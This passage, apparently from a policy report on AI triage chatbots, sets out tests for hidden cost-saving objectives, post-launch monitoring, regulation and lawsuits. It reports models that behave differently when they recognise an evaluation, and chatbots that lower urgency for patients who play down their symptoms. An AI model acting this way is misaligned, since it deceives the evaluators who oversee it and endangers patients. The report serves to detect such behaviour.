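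| Same cases under a patient's, a hospital's and an insurer's instructions | Errors under every set of instructions | Less urgent advice under the payer's instructions |
| Danger named in the explanation against the disposition | The explanation misses the danger too | The explanation names the danger but the disposition falls short |
| Follow-up of patients on both sides of the cut-off | Missed emergencies at every level of estimated risk | Missed emergencies bunched just below the cut-off |

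Each of the patterns in the right-hand column can also have an innocent cause, so the controls matter as much as the tests.

### The same patients on full and empty days

The full-day and empty-day test described earlier works best with cases close to the threshold, because an obvious stroke or cold should get the same answer under any reasonable setting. Evaluators submit each case under both conditions, in random order and close enough together that the same software release handles both. They then compare the urgency ratings, not the appointments offered.

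Small shifts can be worth a lot of money but are hard to detect. In Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard, says that a 3% fall in the rate at which insurers authorise care "could redirect billions". If scarcity lowered the urgency in 3% of cases and nothing else varied, evaluators would need about 260 pairs to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They would need more pairs if the chatbot gave different answers to the same text.

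A difference between the two runs could have an innocent explanation, such as random variation, a software update between them, or opening hours. The emergency department may be the right disposition at two in the morning for a patient who could have seen a GP at two in the afternoon.

A more serious objection is that capacity sometimes should affect the threshold. When an emergency department is full, each unnecessary visit delays other sick people, so a false alarm does more harm. If crowding doubles that harm, a threshold of 1% should rise to about 2%. A threshold of 5% would be justified only if a false alarm did more than five times as much harm as on an ordinary day. The operator may have a good argument for such a high threshold, but it should make that argument openly and not let the software relabel the patients.

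When a published formula includes workload in the priority score, as in the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, an evaluator can read the effect of workload from the weights. The test is for systems whose formula is secret, or that have no formula. Gabriel and Olawuyi come close to running it. Their benchmark includes a scoring scheme for health systems near capacity, which raises from 3 to 8 the penalty for sending a treatable patient to hospital immediately. Because they gave every model the same instructions, the scheme shows which model would suit a full hospital, but it can't show whether any model lowers its ratings when the hospital is full.

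### Instructions from the patient, the hospital and the insurer

This test runs the same cases under different standing instructions. One version tells the system to act for the patient, another for a hospital with few free beds, and a third for an insurer that wants to control costs. None should mention the answer the evaluator expects. Clear emergencies should get the same disposition under all three, and any changes should be limited to borderline cases.

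The best-known demonstration is in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short but not unusually so, with a growth hormone level that many doctors would consider normal. As a children's hormone specialist, GPT-4 wrote to the boy's insurer and strongly recommended treatment. As the insurer's representative, it refused to pay, citing the same test results. As his parents, it wrote him a kind letter explaining why he didn't need the injections.

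This experiment shows that a language model can argue fluently for whichever party it represents, but it is a weak test of the model's judgement. The instructions told the "specialist" to request approval and the "parents" to discourage the boy, so only the insurer's role left the decision open. Harvard Magazine's account says that GPT-4 assessed the case from the specialist's perspective, which makes the experiment sound more neutral than it was. The experiment also covered only one case, about an optional treatment with no life at stake. Yu and colleagues present it as an illustration, and the question they draw from it is the right one for triage, since the patient will usually not know which role the operator has assigned to the model.

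Kohane, a co-author of that review, later measured how far instructions and examples can change a model's triage decisions. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024), he decided which patient a doctor should see first in each of 200 pairs of invented patients. GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with him only slightly better than chance, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.23. He then showed each model 100 of his other decisions as a guide. GPT-4o's kappa rose to 0.26, but Gemini's fell to 0.14 and Claude's to 0.05.

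He summarises such changes in an Alignment Compliance Index:

ACI = (change in agreement with the standard) + λ × (change in agreement between repeated runs)

The index can rise while a model's agreement with Kohane's decisions falls, because it also rewards consistency, to which he gives a weight (λ) of 1. When he told the models to favour whichever patient stood to gain more years of healthy life, GPT-4o got its highest score on the index, 1.07, although its agreement with his decisions fell from 0.17 to 0.09. The score rose because its answers had become identical from run to run. An evaluator looking for a hidden objective should report agreement and consistency separately, because a system that consistently favours the insurer would also score well on consistency.

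The standard is one doctor's opinion and the models are old, but it is still useful to know that instructions meant to improve a model's priorities can make them worse. In another experiment, Kohane changed the standard by one rule, giving priority to every patient with eye pain. GPT-4o had moved closer to his original standard after seeing examples, but it moved further from the new one. An operator that writes "put the patient first" into its instructions has to measure whether the dispositions changed.

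Yamin and colleagues came closest to testing cost-saving instructions in their 2026 triage study. Besides asking models for decisions with no stated priority, they told them how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 100 to 1 down to 1 to 100. At 1 to 10, an unnecessary visit counts as ten times worse than a miss, so a model that follows the instruction exactly escalates only patients who are more than 91% likely to have an emergency. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the requested ratio closely across most of the range, including ratios that prioritised saving resources. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the requested direction but less far, especially at the extremes. A sentence or two in an operator's instructions could therefore make a capable model send home many more patients with emergencies.

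Stating a cost ratio does not guarantee that a model will shift its decisions in the intended direction. In the four diagnostic tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that it moved GPT-5 the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning.

The main innocent explanation for a difference between roles is that almost any role changes the answers. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) added one sentence, such as "You are an emergency department physician", to the instructions of five medical models. On average, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points for emergency cases and fell by about 10 for primary care cases. The effects of adjectives were less predictable. Two models rated more cases as emergencies when the physician was described as "cautious" rather than "bold", and two others did the reverse.

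A chatbot's advice can also depend on who is speaking. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on the cases of 67 patients with brain aneurysms. None of the chatbots hedged when the case was written in the third person. When the patient wrote in the first person and was anxious about treatment, Claude gave no firm recommendation in 13 of the 67 cases.

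Evaluators therefore need control conditions, including no role, an irrelevant role and several wordings of each party's instructions. If the "hospital manager" and "librarian" roles lower the assigned urgency equally, the manager's interests are not the cause.

No one seems to have published a test of a deployed triage system running under a hospital's or an insurer's instructions. The experiments show that an operator could tilt a language model, but not that any operator has. A buyer can investigate whether an operator has done so by running the same cases twice, once with the operator's real instructions and once with neutral ones, and checking which way the answers shift. Ideally, the contract should give the buyer access to both versions.

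### When the explanation and the advice disagree

ChatGPT Health sometimes described a danger correctly and then recommended too little care. A system that recognises danger well but has a high threshold for recommending urgent care would do the same. Evaluators can measure this gap between explanation and advice by removing the recommended level of care from each reply and asking a clinician to judge from the remaining explanation how urgently the patient should be seen. A reply counts as a gap if the clinician chooses more urgent care than the system did, such as hospital instead of a GP.

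If a system has a resource-saving objective, its gaps should mostly favour cheaper care and grow when resources are scarce or the operator's own instructions are in place. Gaps that go equally in both directions suggest that the system reasons badly or that the answer format is poor. The ChatGPT Health replication found that a model that has to pick from a short list may round its advice up or down.

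A chatbot may also be giving way to the patient. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma in more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. The simulated user then played the symptoms down, for instance by saying that the bleeding was "literally just a tiny amount" or worrying about the cost of a wasted trip. The chatbots lowered the urgency and ended the conversation, although they had no new information about the patient's condition.

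From outside, a chatbot that lowers the urgency because the user plays down their symptoms would look very much like one instructed to save money. Having the user exaggerate instead, without adding any facts, helps to tell the two apart. If the chatbot then raises the urgency, it is probably just agreeable. If it lowers the urgency for a reassuring user but won't raise it for an alarmed one, an objective that favours cheaper care becomes more likely. Several of the failures in *SIM-UT* arose instead in the software that routes messages around the model, so evaluators should check the logs before they draw conclusions about the model.

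Agreement between explanation and advice doesn't show that a system's objective is sound either. A model trained to discourage visits may also learn to play down the danger in its explanations. Explanations are also a poor guide to a model's priorities. When Kohane asked the models why they had put one patient first, all three explanations appealed to helping the "worst-off", but GPT-4o and Claude had chosen a 43-year-old with breast cancer, while Gemini had chosen a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, citing the patient's age.

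### Following the patients who were turned away

A hospital can easily check what happened to the patients it admitted. An evaluator who looks only at them will count every false alarm and no misses, and will probably conclude that the threshold is too low. To find the misses, the evaluator has to use hospital and death records to trace the people the system told to stay at home.

The most informative patients are those just below the cut-off. Suppose an evaluator follows 400 of them and finds that 20, or 5%, had an emergency. The operator is then not escalating patients with a 5% risk, so its ratio is at most about 19 to 1. With 400 patients, the estimate could range from about 12 to 1 to 30 to 1, which is precise enough to contradict an operator that claims 99 to 1. This method avoids the calibration problem because it uses real outcomes instead of the system's stated probabilities.

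The average emergency rate among everyone who stayed at home would be a misleading estimate of the chatbot's threshold, because most of those patients had minor complaints and were nowhere near the cut-off. In the earlier example with 2% emergencies, one in 442 of the patients the chatbot didn't escalate had an emergency, so using the average would put the threshold at about 0.2%.

If the system produces no risk score, clinicians can read the conversations without seeing what the system recommended and pick out the borderline patients. In a stronger design, the evaluator sends a random half of the patients just below the cut-off to a nurse the same day. This provides a clinical assessment of people who would otherwise have had none, and it may catch some emergencies in time.

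Emergencies can occur among patients below the cut-off even if nobody chose to save money. A patient may have left out the decisive symptom, or got worse after the assessment. Early treatment can also distort the figures for patients above the cut-off, because someone who gets antibiotics in time may never be recorded as an emergency. And if the evaluator counts only people who reached a hospital, those who had trouble getting there will look healthy, much as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied rated patients with low costs as healthy.

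### Systems that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a system treats evaluators as it treats patients. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite research showing that language models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. Triage tests are easy to recognise because the cases are tidy, symptoms have exact durations, blood tests come with reference ranges, and the message often ends with an instruction to answer in a fixed format. The system can treat evaluators differently without anyone intending to deceive them. A model may have learned to be careful with text that resembles an exam, or an operator may send demonstration accounts to a better model than the one patients get.

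Rewriting the test cases in a patient's style and sending them through the ordinary app makes them harder for the system to recognise as tests, but any change in the answers may then be due to the new wording. A better check is for evaluators to take messages that patients have already sent, remove anything that identifies the sender, and submit the text otherwise unchanged through the test route. If the system was less cautious with the patients than with the evaluators, the route caused the difference, unless the software has since changed or the live system could also see the patient's record. Repeated runs on each route show how much of the difference is due to chance.

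Evaluators can also sample live conversations at random and have clinicians rate each one before seeing what the system recommended. The system cannot behave differently in the sampled conversations, because they involve real patients and evaluators choose them only afterwards. But if 2% of patients had an emergency, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 emergencies, so evaluators should draw extra conversations from just below the cut-off and adjust for this when they calculate the overall rates.

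## Monitoring in service and answering for harm

A test result applies only to the version tested, and triage systems keep changing after launch. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit discussed below, lists changes that OpenAI made to GPT-4o. The company altered the model's style in January and March 2025, and in April it changed ChatGPT's memory so that replies drew on earlier conversations. Another April update made the chatbot so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News as *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). Users saw the same model name throughout, but a test run in December 2024 would have been a poor guide to the advice they got in May 2025.

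### A monitoring scheme

The operator should first keep a full record of each contact, including those the patient abandons. The record should include every message, the disposition exactly as the patient saw it, and any risk score behind it. It should also include the software version, the operator's instructions and settings, the number of appointments free at the time, and any medical records or earlier conversations the system used.

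The version matters because suppliers retire models. In May 2026 the family of a man who had died of an overdose sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's drug advice. The company replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version "that is no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. An outside investigator cannot rerun a retired model, so an operator that rents its model should require the supplier to archive each version.

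The second step is to link the log to records of later emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. The operator should choose the outcomes beforehand, such as death, intensive care or emergency surgery within seven days of advice to wait or stay at home. Many of these events will be unrelated to the advice, since a patient who asks about a rash may be in a car crash the next day. Clinicians therefore have to read each conversation and judge whether the patient needed more urgent care at the time. They should read these conversations mixed in with others that ended well, without knowing which are which, because a reviewer who knows that a patient died may see warning signs in ordinary details.

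Clinicians should also review a random sample of conversations, because complaints are more likely to reveal unnecessary referrals than missed emergencies. Someone who waits six hours in an emergency department with heartburn has a reason to complain, as do the staff, but a person who rests at home through a small heart attack may never learn that the advice was wrong. An operator that adjusts its threshold for sending people to emergency care in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it, and the system will miss more emergencies. The sample doesn't have to be huge, since reading 300 conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of any fault that affects 1% of all conversations.

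The fourth step is to rerun a fixed set of test cases after every update, including changes to the instructions or settings. The set should include red flags, paired cases, the behavioural tests for a misaligned objective and some very long conversations, and the developers should not have access to it. Long conversations are needed because some problems may not appear in single messages. Scott Winters, the man in the lawsuit, alleges that ChatGPT gave fewer disclaimers as his exchanges grew longer. Suppliers of hosted models can change them without notice, so a small daily run is also sensible.

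Finally, the operator should decide before launch which results will suspend the tool. A hypothetical set of rules might be:

- If any red-flag case fails after an update, restore the previous version the same day.
- If a missed emergency traces back to one complaint, such as chest pain, send every patient with that complaint to a nurse until developers fix the fault.
- If clinicians confirm six or more cases of serious preventable harm in a month, suspend the tool.
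- If fewer than 95% of contacts can be linked to later records, stop adding new practices.

The limit of six in the third rule assumes that the tool handles 20,000 contacts a month and that the operator has accepted a rate of one serious harm per 10,000 contacts. That rate would produce an average of two serious harms a month, and chance alone would produce six or more in about 1.7% of months. Even at the accepted rate, then, there is about an 18% chance of at least one needless suspension a year. If the true rate triples, the rule has a 55% chance of catching it in any given month, so detection would take about two months on average. As in triage itself, a lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms.

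Suspension also has drawbacks, because patients go back to the phone queue. The operator needs staff ready to take their calls. Otherwise, whoever has to decide at 5pm on a Friday will probably put off the suspension until Monday.

### What zero harms can prove

Suppose an operator follows *n* contacts and finds no serious harm. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

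(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 in the 3/*n* limit appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the operator has to follow about 30,000 contacts and find no serious harm. If one serious harm occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the operator needs roughly 47,000 contacts to rule out the same rate.

The table applies the rule to the studies Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed, as if each had followed every patient and found no serious harm.

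| Contacts | Number | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch patients whose advice a nurse checked | 126 | 1 in 42 |
| Finnish patients | 877 | 1 in 292 |
| All patients in the pooled analysis | 1,303 | 1 in 434 |
| Everyone recruited in the four studies | 7,043 | 1 in 2,348 |
| Needed to rule out more than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

None of the four studies followed patients over time, so the number of followed contacts is zero and the rule gives no limit. If the 877 Finnish patients had been followed and none had come to serious harm, the limit would be 0.34%, or about 34 serious harms per 10,000 contacts.

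Whether a serious-harm rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on scale. At that rate, 650 of the 6.5 million online clinical requests in England in June 2026 would have ended in serious harm. A national operator might reasonably aim for 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 contacts to establish. Following up contacts is harder than getting enough of them. At the average rate of requests, the 200,000 patients due to get the NHS App's triage tool in its first year would produce 30,000 contacts, enough to establish a rate of 1 in 10,000, in about six weeks.

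### The patients who go missing

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the patients an operator loses track of fare as well as the others. In triage, there is good reason to expect them to fare worse. A patient sent to hospital has a record there within hours, but advice to stay at home often produces no further record. A patient who follows that advice and dies at home appears only in death records. One who survives may end up at a hospital in another region, where nobody asks whether he used an app, and is unlikely to fill in the satisfaction survey.

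A few untraced patients can change the result. Suppose an operator has 30,000 contacts, traces 95% of them and finds no serious harm. The formula gives an upper limit of 1 in 9,500. If five of the 1,500 untraced patients died because of bad advice, the true rate is 1 in 6,000, well above the limit. The operator should therefore report how many patients it could not trace at each level of urgency, and send someone to look for a sample of the untraced patients it told to stay at home.

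Official incident reports have the same weakness. Swedish healthcare providers must by law report serious adverse events, but the inspectorate received only 146 triage-related reports in a little over 11 years, the ones used in the symptom checker test by Ilicki and colleagues. The national telephone triage guideline behind the advice is used in several million cases a year. Even at two million a year, that is about one report for every 150,000 contacts. Given how often studies of telephone triage find under-triage, it seems far more likely that most serious events never reach the inspectorate than that Swedish telephone triage is extraordinarily safe.

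### Who should hold the records

The operator's dashboard can't supply most of this. An app company can't see hospital admissions or deaths unless someone shares the data, and a hospital treating a patient usually doesn't know what the app advised. The operator also chooses what the dashboard displays. As the Finnish study showed, a broad definition of "safe" can raise the reported figure from 83% to 97.6% without changing any dispositions. The people who run the dashboard may also have to defend its numbers when the contract comes up for renewal.

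A better arrangement is for the system to send a copy of each log, at the time of the contact, to an organisation that neither sells nor runs the tool, such as a university or a public health data centre. That organisation would link the logs to hospital and death records, give reviewers copies with the names removed, and publish the results on dates fixed in advance. The operator would still see the results quickly, because it has to fix the faults. NHS England operates the NHS App, so it should not be the only holder of the app's data.

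Keeping chatbot logs raises a serious privacy objection, because people tell chatbots things they have not told their families, and a central store would attract thieves and curious officials. Storing identifiers separately from the text, limiting how long the logs are kept and recording every access would reduce the risk but not remove it. For a public service that sends people home without seeing a clinician, the case for keeping the logs is still stronger, because without them nobody can find out whether the advice is causing deaths.

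Consumer chatbots are harder to monitor because the company often doesn't know who the user is. But OpenAI already lets US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT. It could ask those users for permission to follow their later care, and have outside researchers do the analysis. These users would not be typical of all users, but even a few hundred thousand of them would provide far more evidence than exists now.

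### Reports and investigations

In the UK, patients and clinicians can report suspected faults in medical software to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS staff also have a national system for recording patient safety events. Both depend on someone realising that software was involved, so emergency departments should ask patients what advice they got before coming and where they got it.

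Investigations examine cases in more depth but cover few of them. HSSIB, which investigated the skin cancer case at the start of this report, examines how a service failed and does not assign blame. The law protects what witnesses tell HSSIB, which encourages them to be frank. HSSIB can make recommendations but cannot withdraw a product. When an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, as in the case of Mark Simpson, coroners in England and Wales must send a report to whoever could act. These reports are public, so an operator could turn each relevant one into a new test case within days.

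### Device rules and AI laws

In Great Britain, software with a medical purpose is a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Whether it has such a purpose depends largely on what the manufacturer says it is for. In 2023 the MHRA took the view that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to qualify if its developer makes no medical claims for it, even if many people ask it about chest pain. Many symptom checkers that do qualify have entered the market in Class I, the lowest-risk class, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance and no outside body checks the evidence. The MHRA has proposed moving more software into higher classes. A buyer should ask which class a product is in and, if it is above Class I, ask for the certificate.

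Since 16 June 2025, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents in Great Britain within 15 days of learning about them, or 10 if a patient has died. A company that never follows up with the people it sends home will learn of very few incidents. NHS clinical safety standards (DCB0129 for suppliers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy their products) also require a hazard log and a named clinician responsible for safety, but they do not set a maximum rate of under-triage.

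The EU's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and monitor the system after sale. Operators must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as many medical devices. The dates may change again, and the current legal text will show whether they have.

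The category also has gaps. It is unclear whether "emergency" triage covers a GP practice's online form, even though people with emergencies use it. A general chatbot may fall outside the category because its provider says it is for something else. Systems on the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline in 2030. Operators that want to avoid the new duties therefore have a reason to launch before the start date and avoid significant design changes.

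In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends mainly on who reads its output. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from device regulation, but only software for health professionals, so software that advises patients can still be a device. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not intend to enforce the device requirements for some types of patient software, which it lists in its policy on mobile medical apps, most recently issued in 2022. The list includes questionnaires about symptoms that recommend the most suitable type of healthcare facility, a description that fits symptom checkers. A product can therefore be clearly within the FDA's authority and still reach the public with no review and, in practice, no duty to report incidents. The policy describes checklists and questionnaires, and it is unclear how far it covers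 chatbots that interpret free text.

State laws mostly govern disclosure. California requires clinics and other providers to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since 1 January 2026, section 4999.9 of its Business and Professions Code has also prohibited AI systems from using terms that imply a healthcare licence. Texas requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Illinois goes further and bars AI from providing therapy. None of these laws requires anyone to measure missed emergencies, so a chatbot could carry every required label and still tell someone with a tight chest to rest.

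### Winters v. OpenAI

When regulators do little to prevent harm, patients have to sue after it happens. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that in mid-2025 GPT-4o told him his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure would not be serious until he had had another eight to ten episodes, and advised him to stay in his recliner and limit his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, the chatbot called it "not something dangerous". On 13 July 2025, within a day of that reply, he collapsed with blood clots in both lungs and nearly died. He says his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

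If that account is accurate, the chatbot under-triaged him, invented a threshold for seeking care, and prescribed rest that was itself dangerous. According to Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License*, he also alleges that the conversations triggered no internal alarm or human review. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in ARY News, replies that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, and that blaming chatbots for all of a person's medical decisions "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge".

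Winters brings eight claims, including defective design, negligence, unfair business practices, invasion of privacy and the unlicensed practice of medicine. One of several obstacles he faces is causation, because his lawyers give two accounts that do not fit together neatly. In the first, weeks of rest caused the clots. In the second, which he gives in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, he had symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks and ChatGPT attributed them to something else. If clots were causing his dizziness from the start, the rest may have made them worse but did not create them. A court could accept either account, or parts of both, but each would require different medical evidence.

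Timing is another obstacle, because Section 4999.9, the ban on terms that imply a licence, took effect almost six months after his embolism. The older ban on practising medicine without a licence applied in 2025, but the legislature wrote it for people, and it is unclear whether a company can violate it through its chatbot's replies. The complaint also cites research on ChatGPT Health, a product that did not exist when he fell ill. That research may support pausing ChatGPT Health, but it provides little evidence about GPT-4o.

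Some of the court orders he wants would help other patients, and others might hurt them. He asks the court to halt OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors find them safe, which is close to what a cautious public buyer would demand. But he also wants ChatGPT to end the conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. A person having a heart attack needs a clear instruction to call an ambulance, and perhaps an answer when they ask whether it is necessary. A chatbot that stopped there would fail most of the escalation tests described earlier. He also wants fixed refusals for questions about diagnosis and treatment, which would protect people who have a doctor to call but leave others without help.

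The court has not yet tested these allegations at trial. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, five months before the suit, and opened its health feature to US users the day after the suit was filed. California has brought together a group of earlier suits over GPT-4o, also in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Those cases mostly concern self-harm and delusions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that on 1 December 2026 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Medical claims are also increasing. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

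The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will strengthen the position of European claimants. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. An operator that keeps poor logs would therefore be taking a legal risk as well as a medical one. But in 2021 the EU's top court held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice, and the new directive still excludes pure information. Companies will presumably argue that a chatbot's reply is information, while claimants will argue that producing the reply is the software's function.

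### Misleading information at the front desk

The closest English precedent involves a hospital receptionist. In May 2010 Michael Darnley, aged 26, went to a Croydon emergency department after someone hit him on the head. The receptionist told him he would wait up to four or five hours to be seen, though a triage nurse would normally have seen a patient with a head injury within 30 minutes. He felt too ill to wait and left after 19 minutes without telling anyone. He collapsed at his mother's home with bleeding inside the skull and suffered permanent brain damage.

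Two lower courts rejected his claim. The Court of Appeal's majority worried about making receptionists liable for estimates of waiting times and thought Darnley was responsible for his decision to leave. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The hospital owed him a duty of care from the moment it booked him in, which included taking reasonable care not to give him misleading information that could foreseeably lead to physical injury. The duty applied even though the person at the desk had no medical training. The trial judge had found that Darnley would have stayed if he had known a nurse would see him within half an hour, and that prompt surgery would then have given him a nearly full recovery.

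The judges required only the care that a reasonably competent and well-informed receptionist would take, not precise waiting times. The same reasoning could easily apply to software. Suppose a hospital's check-in screen tells the woman with the tight chest that she will wait four hours, because it uses the average for all patients, when nurses see everyone with chest pain within ten minutes. If she goes home and dies, the hospital could hardly defend itself by saying that a screen misled her rather than a receptionist. A practice would be in a similar position if its software told patients that it was medically safe to wait two days when the real reason for the wait was a lack of appointments.

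The precedent is weaker for a public chatbot. Darnley was already the hospital's patient, while someone who types symptoms into ChatGPT has not registered with any health service, and OpenAI says it is not providing one. A court would first have to decide whether the company owed that person a duty. The standard of care is also uncertain. A system that interprets symptoms does much more than a receptionist, so a judge might compare it with a triage nurse. If a hospital buys its software from a supplier, the patient can generally sue the hospital, which then has to recover the money under its contract with the supplier, so hospitals should settle those terms before they sign.

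Darnley's case depended on small facts: what the receptionist had told him, when he left and what he would have done with the right information. A friend who was with him at the desk could give evidence, but a patient using an app alone at home has only the log as evidence of the exchange.
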